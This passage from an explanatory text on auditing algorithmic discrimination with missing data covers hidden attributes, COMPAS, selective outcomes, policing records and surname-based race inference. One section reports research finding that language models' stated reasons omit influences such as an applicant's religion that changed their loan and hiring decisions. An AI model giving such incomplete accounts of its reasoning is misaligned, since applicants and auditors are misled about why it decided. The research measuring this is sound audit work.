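The fair model is wrongly flagged only if the missing attribute is very influential, for example if it raises the chance of acceptance by 60 points and is 50 points rarer in the protected group. A much weaker attribute can hide discrimination. In the second case, it could raise the chance of acceptance by 50 points and be 20 points more common in the protected group. A threshold of 0.25 is also high compared with real disparities. The raw gap in the Boston mortgage data was 18 points, so a gap of that size in every stratum would have been below the threshold even before anyone collected the missing columns.

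Raising the tolerance τ reduces false flags but lets more discrimination go undetected, and lowering it does the reverse. If hidden attributes can contribute up to h in either direction, τ must be at least h to avoid flagging fair strata, but discrimination as large as τ + h can then go undetected, which is 50 percentage points when both are 0.25. A tolerance works better against random fluctuations than against hidden attributes, because random fluctuations shrink as the sample grows and a hidden attribute's contribution does not.

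Random fluctuations can also use up the tolerance. In a stratum of ten men and ten women who each have a 50% chance of acceptance, the men's and women's acceptance rates will differ by more than 25 percentage points about 26% of the time by chance alone.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst is auditing. If the analyst built the model, they know its inputs, and nothing else can affect its predictions. Hidden attributes are a greater concern when the decisions came from people, or from a vendor's model with undisclosed inputs. Even a recorded attribute can be partly hidden once the software sorts its values into ranges. One range in the student data covers everyone who raised a hand between 23 and 50 times, and female students might cluster near the top of it.

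### Why the causal search needs complete data

DiscriLens finds direct causes with a fast version of *greedy equivalence search*. This algorithm starts from a graph without arrows and keeps adding whichever arrow most improves a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. It then removes arrows as long as this improves the score. As Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026) explain in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, the algorithm assumes *sufficiency*, meaning there are no hidden confounders. If a hidden confounder creates an association, the algorithm can represent it only with arrows between recorded attributes.

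Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with a good credit history and 10% of the others, regardless of group. Half of each group has a good history. The data omit credit history but record who has a store card, which the lender never considers. People with good histories are more likely to have a card, and so are members of the comparison group.

| | Comparison group | Good history | Approved | Protected group | Good history | Approved |
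|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store card | 150 | 60% | 58% | 50 | 80% | 74% |
| No card | 50 | 20% | 26% | 150 | 40% | 42% |

The lender approves half of each group, and card holders are approved more often than other people. The card came before the decision, so an analyst would rule out an arrow from the decision to the card. That leaves only an arrow from the card to the decision to account for the association, and DiscriLens would treat the card as resolving unless the user objected. Because the card is a collider, like job grade in the earlier pay example, the protected group now appears to have a 16-point advantage among both card holders and other people. If the lender had approved the protected group 10 points less often at each level of credit history, the group would still appear to be 6 points ahead.

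A larger sample may not help the search either. Zhu and colleagues cite simulations in which the fast version was most precise at about 400 cases and became less precise beyond that, because the penalty for complexity had less effect.

Other algorithms do not assume sufficiency. *Fast causal inference* marks a connection as ambiguous when a hidden common cause could explain it. *Causal pathways to social and occupational functioning in the first episode* uses a hybrid method to study people with schizophrenia. The method begins with a search that assumes no hidden common causes, then tests the resulting graph for signs of them. These methods reach fewer definite conclusions. In DiscriLens, they would leave the user unsure whether some attributes cause the decision.

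### An expert changes two labels

Wang and colleagues tried DiscriLens with a professor who had taught for more than ten years. For the student data, the search suggested four resolving attributes: how often students viewed announcements, how often they raised a hand, how many days they were absent, and which parent was responsible for them. The professor accepted all four, although it is hard to see why the responsible parent should justify a gap between male and female students.

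Male and female students in the training data had different proportions of high scores, but DiscriLens flagged no strata. The professor suspected that attributes such as absences explained the difference. He removed absences and the responsible parent from the resolving attributes. DiscriLens then flagged some groups, which he took as confirmation.

The risk difference in a stratum is the same whether an attribute is missing from the data or the user left it out of the strata. So if the school had never recorded absences or which parent was responsible for a student, an analyst would have seen the same flagged groups. The professor suspected that the data omitted attributes relevant to performance, and said that two analysts might reach opposite conclusions.

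False flags do harm when someone acts on them. In the same study, a machine-learning expert applied the Reject Option correction method to every group that DiscriLens flagged in one model's predictions. Most of the flags in the student predictions indicated discrimination against male students. After the correction, the model was less accurate and discriminated against female students. If a hidden attribute had produced some of the flags, a correction like this would have introduced unequal treatment where there had been none.

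### A test for missing features

An analyst can sometimes check whether the recorded attributes are enough to explain a model's decisions. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for auditors who have people's risk scores and later outcomes but cannot run the scoring model. They use the same attributes to train a *mimic model*, which predicts the score, and an *outcome model*, which predicts what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both models are sums of separate curves for each attribute or pair of attributes, so an auditor can compare, for example, age's effect on the score with its effect on the outcome.

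The test for missing features compares the two models' errors. Let X be the recorded attributes and U a hidden one, and treat the outcome Y as a number for simplicity:

S = aX + c₁U

Y = bX + c₂U + noise

Neither model can use U, but each can predict part of it from X. If V is the part of U that X doesn't predict, the mimic model's error is c₁V and the outcome model's error is c₂V plus the noise. Because both errors contain V, they correlate across people. If either c₁ or c₂ is zero, V drops out of one model's errors and the correlation disappears.

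Tan and colleagues applied the method to four scores:

| Score | What it predicts | Typical error of the best mimic | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 2.0 on a scale of 1–10 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | Default on a loan | 2.5 on a scale of 2–36 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | 14 on a scale of 0–500 | Zero or slightly positive |
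| Stop-and-frisk | Possession of a weapon | 0 on a scale of 0–5 | Indistinguishable from zero |

The stop-and-frisk score was a published formula that assigned 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other signs. The mimic model recovered those weights exactly. The Chicago data contained 16 attributes, but the police said their score used only eight. The mimic model gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex.

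COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case, gave a different result. The data came from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. The correlation suggests that these data lack something that both affects the score and predicts reoffending. More complex models did no better at imitating the score. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the mimic's typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Tan and colleagues therefore concluded that missing features were a bigger problem than sample size.

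Correlated errors can also occur when no column is missing, if the score and the outcome both depend on a combination of recorded attributes that is too complicated for either model to learn. The failure of the more complex models makes this explanation less likely for COMPAS. None of the four datasets had an important column deliberately deleted, so it is unclear how small an omission the test would detect.

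The test misses some omitted attributes. Suppose a score adds points for having a tattoo, and tattoos have nothing to do with reoffending. The outcome model predicts just as well without that column, so the errors do not correlate, even though an auditor would want to find such an input. The test also misses a hidden attribute that the recorded ones predict almost perfectly, because V is then close to zero. The mimic model will assign the hidden attribute's influence to the recorded attributes that predict it, one of which might be race.

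A positive result does not identify the missing attribute or show whether the protected group has more of it. It also gives little information about how heavily the score relies on that attribute. If V is the mimic model's only source of error, doubling c₁ doubles every error and leaves the correlation unchanged.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, counted the missing items. COMPAS combines questionnaire answers into subscales, and its documentation lists the questions behind each one. Even after the researchers had added probation records, their data covered only some of them:

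| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

Apart from a defendant's age and age at first arrest, the data therefore contain 4 of the 26 items used for the general score and 11 of the 26 used for the violent score. Critics had often said that COMPAS used 137 inputs, the number of questions in the full questionnaire. Its developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), rejected that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances* and said the risk assessment has six inputs. The company apparently counts a whole subscale as one input.

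ProPublica had reported that Black defendants received higher scores even after it controlled for criminal history, age and sex. Rudin and colleagues objected that ProPublica had controlled for age with three broad bins. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so they were probably also younger than white defendants in the same bin, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. A regression with such bins can therefore attribute to race a difference in scores that is due to age.

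Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age to isolate the effect of age. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate terms, that no subscale can lower the score, and that at most ages someone in the data had the least risky answer to every question. Under these assumptions, the lowest scores show the effect of age alone, even though most of the questionnaire is missing. The lowest general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 until about 50 and by 0.021 after that. The lowest violent score fell by 0.205 points a year before age 22, so it was about 0.4 points higher at 18 than at 20.

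They subtracted the effect of age from the general score, then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 in a more flexible one. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

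Groups can differ noticeably even when adding group to a model improves its accuracy only slightly. If two equally large groups differed by about 0.22 points on average, and group were unrelated to the other attributes, adding group to the linear model would reduce the error by about this much. Rudin and colleagues estimate that being four years younger has an effect of the same size, 0.22 points, for someone under 33. The attributes covered by the 22 missing questions, on work, education and drugs, could explain such a gap. Whether they would justify it depends on whether they are resolving.

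Rudin and colleagues make a similar objection to Tan and colleagues' comparison of the mimic and outcome models. If age is related to unrecorded answers, the mimic model will use age to make up for them, and its estimate of age's effect will be wrong. Rudin and colleagues' own method avoids this problem if its assumptions hold, but only the developer can check them.

The developer's reply partly supported them. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote the company as saying that the linear formula in its guide was an informal description, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the relationship with criminal history became somewhat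 clearer, but they could not take the analysis further without the other two subscales.

In an earlier draft, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) also made an error, writing that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The published version corrected this to say that ProPublica had used the three age bins. Anyone could check the claim because ProPublica had released its data and code, whereas claims about COMPAS can't be checked this way.

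The dispute also affects research on algorithmic fairness. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, reports that papers in the field commonly use ProPublica's data as a benchmark. Researchers can still use the data to compare prediction methods, but the data are weak evidence of which attributes COMPAS responds to.

### Paired inputs

An auditor who can run a model can use a more direct method, the *paired-input test*. The auditor submits the same case twice with one attribute changed and compares the decisions. Everything else in the two inputs is identical, so hidden attributes cannot differ between them. The professor who tried DiscriLens asked for a similar "what-if" function. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending out invented CVs under different names.

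Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They wrote pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

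GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The net gap understates how often the name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, 953 in favour of the white name and 443 in favour of the Black name. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 15% of pairs, five times its net gap. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model might also respond differently to two white names. Testing pairs of names from the same group would show how often this happens.

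A name can also suggest social class or age, so changing it may change more than perceived race. More importantly, the test measures only the direct effect of what the auditor edits. The bank model described earlier had turned a penalty for group membership into a penalty for living in a district. The model never receives group membership, so adding it to the form would change nothing, and the bank would pass the test. Editing the district would expose the penalty, but an auditor would only try this if they already suspected the district mattered.

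### Models that read free text

That limitation is more serious with free text. A table has a fixed number of columns, but nobody can list every attribute of a CV or a letter. A model could respond to the text's tone or length, a hobby it mentions or a spelling mistake.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. One language model read 30 applications and proposed attributes that might influence a decision. Language models then wrote versions of each application with a proposed attribute added or removed, and the researchers compared seven models' decisions across these versions for hiring, loans and university admissions. They dropped any attribute that a model cited in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

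Some of the attributes they found would be missing from most tables of applicants:

| Task | Attribute | Model | Increase in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ability in Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

The job advertisement did not ask for Spanish, and a follow-up experiment suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the ability to speak several languages. If so, Spanish is partly a proxy attribute. The gender effects all favoured women and the race effects all favoured minorities, as in most of Gao and colleagues' results for newer models.

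Reading a model's explanation would not have revealed these influences. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other, without mentioning religion in either case. Models also differ in how much they disclose. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

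Editing text is harder than changing a value in a column. Making a letter more formal may also make it longer or clearer, and the model's decision might depend on length or clarity instead. Arcuschin and colleagues used an automated check for such side effects, which rejected 42% of the proposed attributes, but they accept that some flawed edits probably passed. Their method also found 34 of the 40 secret biases they had planted in a model's instructions. In ordinary use, it can test only the attributes that a person or a language model proposes.

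A paired-input test also estimates only one of the two quantities that determine a group's disadvantage. It estimates d, the effect of an attribute on decisions, but not m, the difference in how common the attribute is between groups. If formal writing were 30 percentage points less common among one group of loan applicants, its effect on Gemma 3 27B's decisions would lower that group's approval rate by about 1.3 percentage points. To measure m, an auditor would need real applications and each applicant's group.

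## When outcomes, values or people are missing selectively

In real applications, an auditor's records have gaps. Some applicants leave questions blank. Lenders never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, and police files omit everyone officers saw but did not stop. Random gaps mostly reduce the precision of a measured disparity, but gaps distort it when their cause is related to both group membership and the result under study.

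### Three kinds of missing value

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. Let V be a value that some records lack, such as an applicant's race, and let W be the information that every record contains, such as how the person applied and what the lender decided.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The chance that V is missing is the same for everyone | A fault wipes the race field on a random tenth of loan applications |
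| Missing at random given what is recorded | Among people with the same W, the chance does not depend on V | Online applicants skip the race question more often than branch applicants, but race makes no difference within either channel |
| Missing not at random | The chance depends on V even among people with the same W | Black applicants who fear bias skip the question more often than white applicants with the same records |

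The wiped forms only shrink the sample. An analyst can correct for the missing online answers by weighting. If half of the online applicants answer and everyone in a branch does, counting each online answer twice restores the right mix of online and branch applicants. When fear of bias causes the gaps, the right weights depend on the missing answers. An analyst cannot rule this out from the records, because checking whether Black applicants skipped the question more often requires knowing which of the blank forms are theirs.

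Selective nonresponse biases some statistics more than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are Black, half of them leave the question about race blank, and everyone else answers it. Black applicants then make up 11% of the answers instead of 20%. The approval rate among Black applicants who answered will still be accurate for the whole group if they are typical of it, but it will be too high if those who didn't answer were more likely to be rejected.

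*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal graphs to show why data are missing. Missingness has its own node, with arrows from whatever causes it. If everyone with a value below 20 withholds it, the arrow comes from the value itself, and no amount of data collected this way will recover the full distribution of values.

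### Filling in missing values

Many models need a number in every field, so engineers replace missing values with estimates, which is called *imputation*. Imputation can create a disparity between groups that don't actually differ. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of test scores, and a college admits everyone above a cut-off. Scores are missing for 10% of the comparison group and 40% of the protected group, perhaps because fewer people in the protected group live near a test centre. Within each group, the missing scores are no better or worse than the others.

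| Replacement for a missing score | Share truly above the cut-off | Comparison group admitted | Protected group admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average score | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| The average score | 70% | 73% | 82% |
| A random draw from the recorded scores | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If 40% of people pass, the average score is below the cut-off, so everyone without a score fails. If 70% pass, the average is above the cut-off, so everyone without a score passes. The same method therefore hurts the protected group at a selective college and helps it at a less selective one.

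Random draws equalise the groups' admission rates but not their error rates. The college would admit 94% of qualified applicants in the comparison group but only 76% in the protected group, because more of the protected group's qualified applicants depend on a random draw.

Other ways of handling missing scores also have drawbacks. An engineer could fill in each group's own average, but two applicants with identical forms would receive different scores because of their group. Predicting the score from a postcode introduces a proxy attribute. So does giving the model an indicator of which scores are missing, because in this example scores are missing four times as often in the protected group. Dropping incomplete records would discard 40% of that group.

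Imputation can also mislead the analyst. If savings are a resolving attribute and some records lack them, filling in the average puts all those applicants in the same stratum even though their real savings differ. If the lender knew the real figures, savings act as a hidden attribute within that stratum, and any difference in savings between the groups contributes its d × m to the measured disparity.

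### Repayment records cover only borrowers

A missing outcome is harder to replace when an earlier decision prevented it from happening. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants who would repay a loan. A lender accepted 80 from the comparison group but only 50 from the protected group. A new model approves 80% of these past borrowers in each group. On the lender's data, the model satisfies *equal opportunity*, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group.

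Among the creditworthy people whom the lender had turned away, the model would approve only 40%, again in both groups. Its approval rates for all creditworthy applicants are therefore

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% in the comparison group

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% in the protected group

The lender's past rejections have produced a 12-point gap that no test on borrowers would reveal.

Goel and colleagues worked out what an analyst can recover when the records of rejected applicants are missing altogether. Let X be the recorded features, A the protected attribute and Y repayment. The answer depends on how the lender made its earlier decisions:

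| Earlier decisions | Chance of repayment given X and A | Distribution of X and A among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, using only X and A | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Human, using unrecorded facts that affect repayment only through X | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Human, using unrecorded facts that affect repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

An automated system that sees only X and A cannot pick out the better risks among people who share the same X and A, so the borrowers it approves are representative of everyone with those values. A human may be able to, just as an officer might frisk someone because of a nervous answer that is never recorded. Adding an algorithm's advice to a human decision does not change these results.

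Recovery also requires some borrowers of every type. A lender with a strict cut-off has no borrowers below it, so an analyst has to extrapolate to learn about people in that range.

The missing distribution of X and A matters even for demographic parity, which ignores repayment. A model's approval rate for a group depends on the features of everyone in the group who applies, so equal approval rates among past borrowers do not guarantee equal rates among future applicants.

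Goel and colleagues deleted training records for people whom a simple model rated as unlikely to have the favourable outcome, and left the test data complete. They then trained several standard fairness algorithms. On the COMPAS data, the Reject Option method left a gap between groups in favourable predictions of 2 percentage points on the reduced training data and 27 points on the test data. On census income data, another method, which adjusts error rates, left a gap in false positive rates of under 1 point in training and 7 points in the test. The deletions depended only on recorded attributes, so these failures occurred in the most favourable of the three cases in the table.

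Goel and colleagues also cite Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, who examined a supposedly equal-opportunity classifier trained on New York's police stops. If applied to the city's general population, it would target 14% to 15% of innocent Black people, compared with 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people.

Lenders could solve part of the problem by keeping the applications they reject, which would give them the distribution of X and A. For hiring and other selection processes with several rounds, Goel and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs only the recoverable probabilities of success at each round. On three datasets, it performed about as well as an algorithm given the full distribution. Neither remedy helps if the people who made the earlier decisions relied on impressions they didn't record.

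### Judges assigned almost at random

Researchers can sometimes use chance to work around unrecorded impressions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 268 judges decided whether defendants could go free before trial. Judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which the study defines as missing a court date or being arrested again. Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

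The economists wanted to know whether judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates. The city's courts rotate judges through shifts, so chance largely determines which judge hears a case in a given court at a given time. Every judge therefore sees defendants from the same pool.

An invented judge shows why this helps. She hears 100 white defendants and releases 78, of whom 15 commit misconduct. She also hears 100 Black defendants and releases 66, of whom 18 commit misconduct. Suppose we know that, if released, 30% of all white defendants and 40% of all Black defendants would commit misconduct. We can then fill in the rest:

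| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not commit misconduct | 63 of 70, or 90% | 48 of 60, or 80% | 10 |
| Would commit misconduct | 15 of 30, or 50% | 18 of 40, or 45% | 5 |

The average risk across both groups is 35%, so the weighted gap is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5, or about 8 points. The other 4 points of the raw 12-point gap come from the difference in average risk between the groups.

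The remaining task is to estimate those averages. A judge who released everyone would reveal them, but no judge did. Arnold and colleagues therefore looked at how misconduct rates among released defendants varied with judges' leniency and extended the trend to full release. If misconduct among released Black defendants were 30% for judges who release 70% of them and 35% for judges who release 85%, a straight line would reach 40% at full release.

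In the real data, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, after adjustment for court and time. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points (62%) remained among defendants with equal potential for misconduct. Controlling for attributes such as criminal history and type of charge would have removed another 0.7 points, an example of included-variable bias.

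The result depends on extrapolating the trend, but it held up under several ways of doing so. The study also relies on misconduct as the police recorded it. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will rearrest more of the people who live there, and the study will count this as a real difference in risk. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and set out to measure only the disparity that bail decisions add. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend the approach to algorithmic recommendations, where outcomes are also observed selectively.

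### People the police never stopped

The bail data include every defendant who came before a judge in the cases studied, but omit people whom officers could have arrested and didn't. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* how such an omission can reverse the apparent direction of discrimination. They define an *encounter* as any sighting of a civilian by the police, whether or not a stop follows. Police records usually cover only the encounters that lead to a stop.

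Suppose officers have 1,000 encounters with each of two groups, and in each group 100 encounters are serious and the rest minor. Officers stop everyone in a serious encounter and use force in 20% of those stops. They also stop members of the protected group in 200 minor encounters and use force in 2% of those stops.

| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious encounters | 100 | 100 |
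| Stops in minor encounters | 0 | 200 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 24 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 8% |
| Force per encounter | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Members of the protected group face more force because officers stop them in situations where they would leave others alone. These unnecessary stops rarely turn violent, so they lower the group's average force per stop. An analyst with only the stop records would therefore conclude that officers are much gentler with the protected group.

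Recording the seriousness of each stop would not solve this. The analyst would find that force is equally common in both groups' serious stops, but would have no minor stops from the comparison group to set against the other group's 200. The four extra uses of force would still not show up as a disparity.

Knox and colleagues offer two corrections. If researchers can count encounters, perhaps from traffic cameras, they can multiply force per stop by the share of encounters that led to a stop. Here that gives 8% × 30% = 2.4% and 20% × 10% = 2.0%. Without such counts, they need an outside estimate of ρ, the share of the protected group's stops that officers would not have made had the person belonged to the comparison group. The effect of race on force among the people stopped from the protected group is then the measured difference plus ρ times the comparison group's rate of force per stop.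 In the example, two thirds of the stops are discriminatory, so the effect is

−12 + 2/3 × 20 = +1.3 percentage points

which matches the four extra uses of force in 300 stops. The corrections assume that the records contain every use of force, and that officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances once the analyst has adjusted for what the records show.

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, taking ρ from earlier research. The usual analysis implied that officers had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The estimated share of force against these groups that was discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. In *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later corrected a table of estimates that depended on ρ, so the exact size of these increases deserves some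 caution.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, need fewer assumptions because they estimate a ratio. They multiply the ratio of force per stop by a correction for how over-represented the protected group is among stops:

ratio per encounter = ratio per stop × (odds that a stop involves the protected group ÷ odds that an encounter does)

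In the example, this is 0.4 × (3 ÷ 1) = 1.2, the same as 2.4% divided by 2.0%. In the New York records, force per stop was 1.29 times as high for Black people as for white people. After the correction, the ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which outside data were used as a proxy for encounters.

These corrected ratios are much less certain than their size suggests. Nobody had counted encounters, so Zhao and colleagues used New York-area population figures and a national survey of contact with the police instead. The highest ratio comes from comparing New York's stops with the whole country's population. If officers spend more time in Black neighbourhoods, they see more Black people than a census would suggest, and the true ratio per encounter is lower. Knox and colleagues also doubt that population figures can replace counts of encounters, since police often stop people who live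 elsewhere.

Phone location data can cover some of the people missing from police records. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses the recorded speeds of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, including drivers the police never stopped. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

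Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend a narrower use of selected records. A prosecutor reads the file of someone the police have arrested and decides whether to bring charges. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so a researcher can still ask whether changing the race in the file would change the decision. Researchers can estimate the answer under *subset ignorability*, which requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded attributes, a person's actual race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the file described them as Black, or as white. The condition would fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher lacks, and such statements were more common in white people's cases.

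The two positions differ partly because they concern different questions. In the example of police stops, officers treat people alike once they have stopped them, and an analyst who knows how serious each stop was could show this for the serious stops. That finding would answer Gaebler and colleagues' question about the second decision, but it would not show how much more force a group suffers overall. Subset ignorability is also easier to believe for a prosecutor who works from a written file than for an officer whose sense of threat affects both the stop and the use of force.

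### Selection and counterfactual fairness

Jake Fawkes, Robin Evans and Dino Sejdinovic argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* that selection also undermines causal definitions of fairness. Most causal models in fairness research, like the usual Berkeley graph, assume that the noise terms are independent and that nothing causes the protected attribute. Together, these assumptions imply *ignorability*, which means, for example, that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would on average have looked just like the women who applied.

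This might be roughly true of a whole population, since sex at birth is close to random, but applicants are not a random sample. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are strong candidates. Strong candidates score 160 on the admission test and the others 150, regardless of sex. Women face more discouragement, which deters weaker candidates most:

| | Strong candidates who apply | Others who apply | Average score of applicants |
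|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 20% | 156.7 |
| Women | 20% | 5% | 158.0 |

In a causal model fitted to the applicants, being female would appear to raise scores by 1.3 points. A predictor built from the model's residuals would subtract those points from every woman's score, penalising her because the other women who applied despite the same discouragement were unusually good.

The model would be right only if selection reduced women's applications by the same proportion at every level of ability. Here strong women are half as likely to apply as strong men, but other women are a quarter as likely as other men. If 10% of the other women had applied, both ratios would be one half and the average scores would match.

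Fawkes and his co-authors derive a test from this condition and apply it to Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from US census data. Women are about 48% as likely as men to appear in it. If that ratio held for each person, no woman could have more than a 48% chance of inclusion. But the dataset includes everyone in the census data who meets fixed rules, such as having worked some hours and earned more than $100. A woman who meets the rules is therefore certain to appear, so no model with independent noise can give the correct counterfactuals. The test detects only clear violations, so passing it would be little evidence that the condition holds.

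As in the Berkeley example, a counterfactually fair predictor built from such a model still satisfies demographic parity among the people in the dataset, but the authors argue that it has no further causal meaning. Methods that separate direct from indirect effects rely on the same independence. The formal argument about selection covers sex but not race. A child's race is correlated at birth with their family's wealth and neighbourhood, so the authors reject ignorability for race even in the whole population.

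### Audits with some of the group labels

An auditor may have everyone's features and outcomes but know which group only some people belong to. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether the missing group data changes an audit's recommendation. The study used American census survey data to predict income, employment, public health coverage and changing address. Each simulated audit used a fixed rule to choose between ordinary training and four methods meant to reduce disparities between groups defined by race, sex or both.

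Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the training and correction steps. In most settings the labels were hidden at random, but in others people outside the largest combination of race and sex were more likely to have theirs hidden. Tomar then checked whether the audit still chose the same method as it had with complete labels.

| Labels available | Audits that chose a different method |
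|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 33.0% |
| 20% | 40.7% |
| 10% | 43.4% |
| None | 60.2% |
| All settings with hidden labels | 37.3% |
| Complete labels, audit run again | 53.8% |

The last row is the baseline, a rerun of the whole audit with every label present and a different random seed. Rerunning the audit this way changed the choice more often than hiding labels did, except when no labels remained.

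That exception arises because the rule breaks ties alphabetically. Without any labels, two of the correction methods cannot make any correction and produce exactly the same model as ordinary training, so the name of the chosen method can change while its predictions stay the same. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell from 60.2% to 43.7%, below the baseline.

These results do not show that missing labels are harmless. Each rerun in the baseline also drew a new sample of people, whereas the comparison with hidden labels kept the sample fixed. A baseline that varied only the algorithm's randomness would be lower, and some of the settings with hidden labels might exceed it. Hiding labels changed more than a third of the choices, and about half of those changes remained when Tomar required a margin of at least one percentage point between methods. The study also simulated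 only one pattern of group-dependent loss.

Tomar hid the group labels from training and correction but used all of them to choose between the methods and measure the results. An auditor without those labels would have to estimate the disparities from the people whose group is known, or infer everyone else's group from other data.

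## Estimating disparities by inferring the missing protected attribute

In the United States, analysts who lack applicants' race usually infer it from surnames and addresses, which almost every lender, insurer and government agency has on file. These inferences are wrong for many individuals, but an audit only needs to estimate the gap between groups, so its accuracy depends on whether the errors are related to the outcome.

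### Surname and location

The standard method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for studies of health care. It starts from P(r | s), the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r. The US Census Bureau publishes these shares for common surnames. BISG then takes account of P(g | r), the share of all members of group r who live in area g:

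P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator covers every group r′, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose that 60% of the people in a state with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. One of them lives in a census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, where 0.2% of the state's Black residents and 0.05% of its white residents live. The calculation has three steps:

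1. For Black, multiply 60% by 0.2% to get 0.12%.
2. For white, multiply 40% by 0.05% to get 0.02%.
3. Divide the first product by the sum of both: 0.12 ÷ 0.14 is about 86%.

BISG assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race. In the example, this means that white people with this surname are as likely to live in the tract as other white people. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives who share a surname may live near each other. If a large white family had settled in the tract, so that 0.2% of the state's white people with that surname lived there, the correct probability would be only 60%.

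Broad racial categories cause a similar problem. The census counts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin as Asian, although they have different surnames and live in different places. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Asian person named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States. Census figures also become outdated as people move, and they describe residents, whereas an auditor wants to know about applicants.

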